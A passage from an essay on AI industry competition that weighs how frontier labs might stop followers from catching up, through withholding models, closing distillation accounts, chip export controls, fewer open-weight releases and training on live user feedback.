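Leaders could keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic partly does with Mythos. Followers can't distil a model without access to its outputs. But a company that doesn't sell access to its best model gives up revenue it needs for chips, and much of the benefit would disappear if one competitor released a similar model. Withholding models to stop followers would also make it harder for outsiders to see how far ahead the leader is.

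Blocking particular customers costs less but works less well. Developers can close suspicious accounts and enforce their terms, but a follower can also get training data from conversations that ordinary users have posted, as Gudibande and colleagues did. A follower also keeps any answers it collected before its account was closed.

Chip limits would affect all three ways of catching up. Even a distilled model needs compute for large-scale reinforcement learning and for serving its users. On 16 November 2026, the US government announced tighter restrictions on advanced chip sales to China. Epoch AI had already thought it unlikely that the gap between Chinese and American AI would narrow much in the following two or three years, partly because of such controls, and Zhipu's chief executive has said it may be widening. Chinese companies can still rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and China may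 eventually make enough of its own.

Followers might also stop publishing their weights. Alibaba has shown signs of releasing fewer open models, and Meta has gone back and forth on whether to release its own. If followers stopped, they would remain as close to the frontier as before, but everyone who builds on their work would lose access to their new models.

Human feedback could widen the gap too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could dominate one area by training directly on feedback from their users as it arrives. Open developers find this hard to match, because people run open-weight models on their own computers and the developers never see what they do. A follower could still distil the improved model, but only after user feedback had improved it. The advantage would belong to the company that runs the product, and its users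 would have no more say than GPT-4o's users did.
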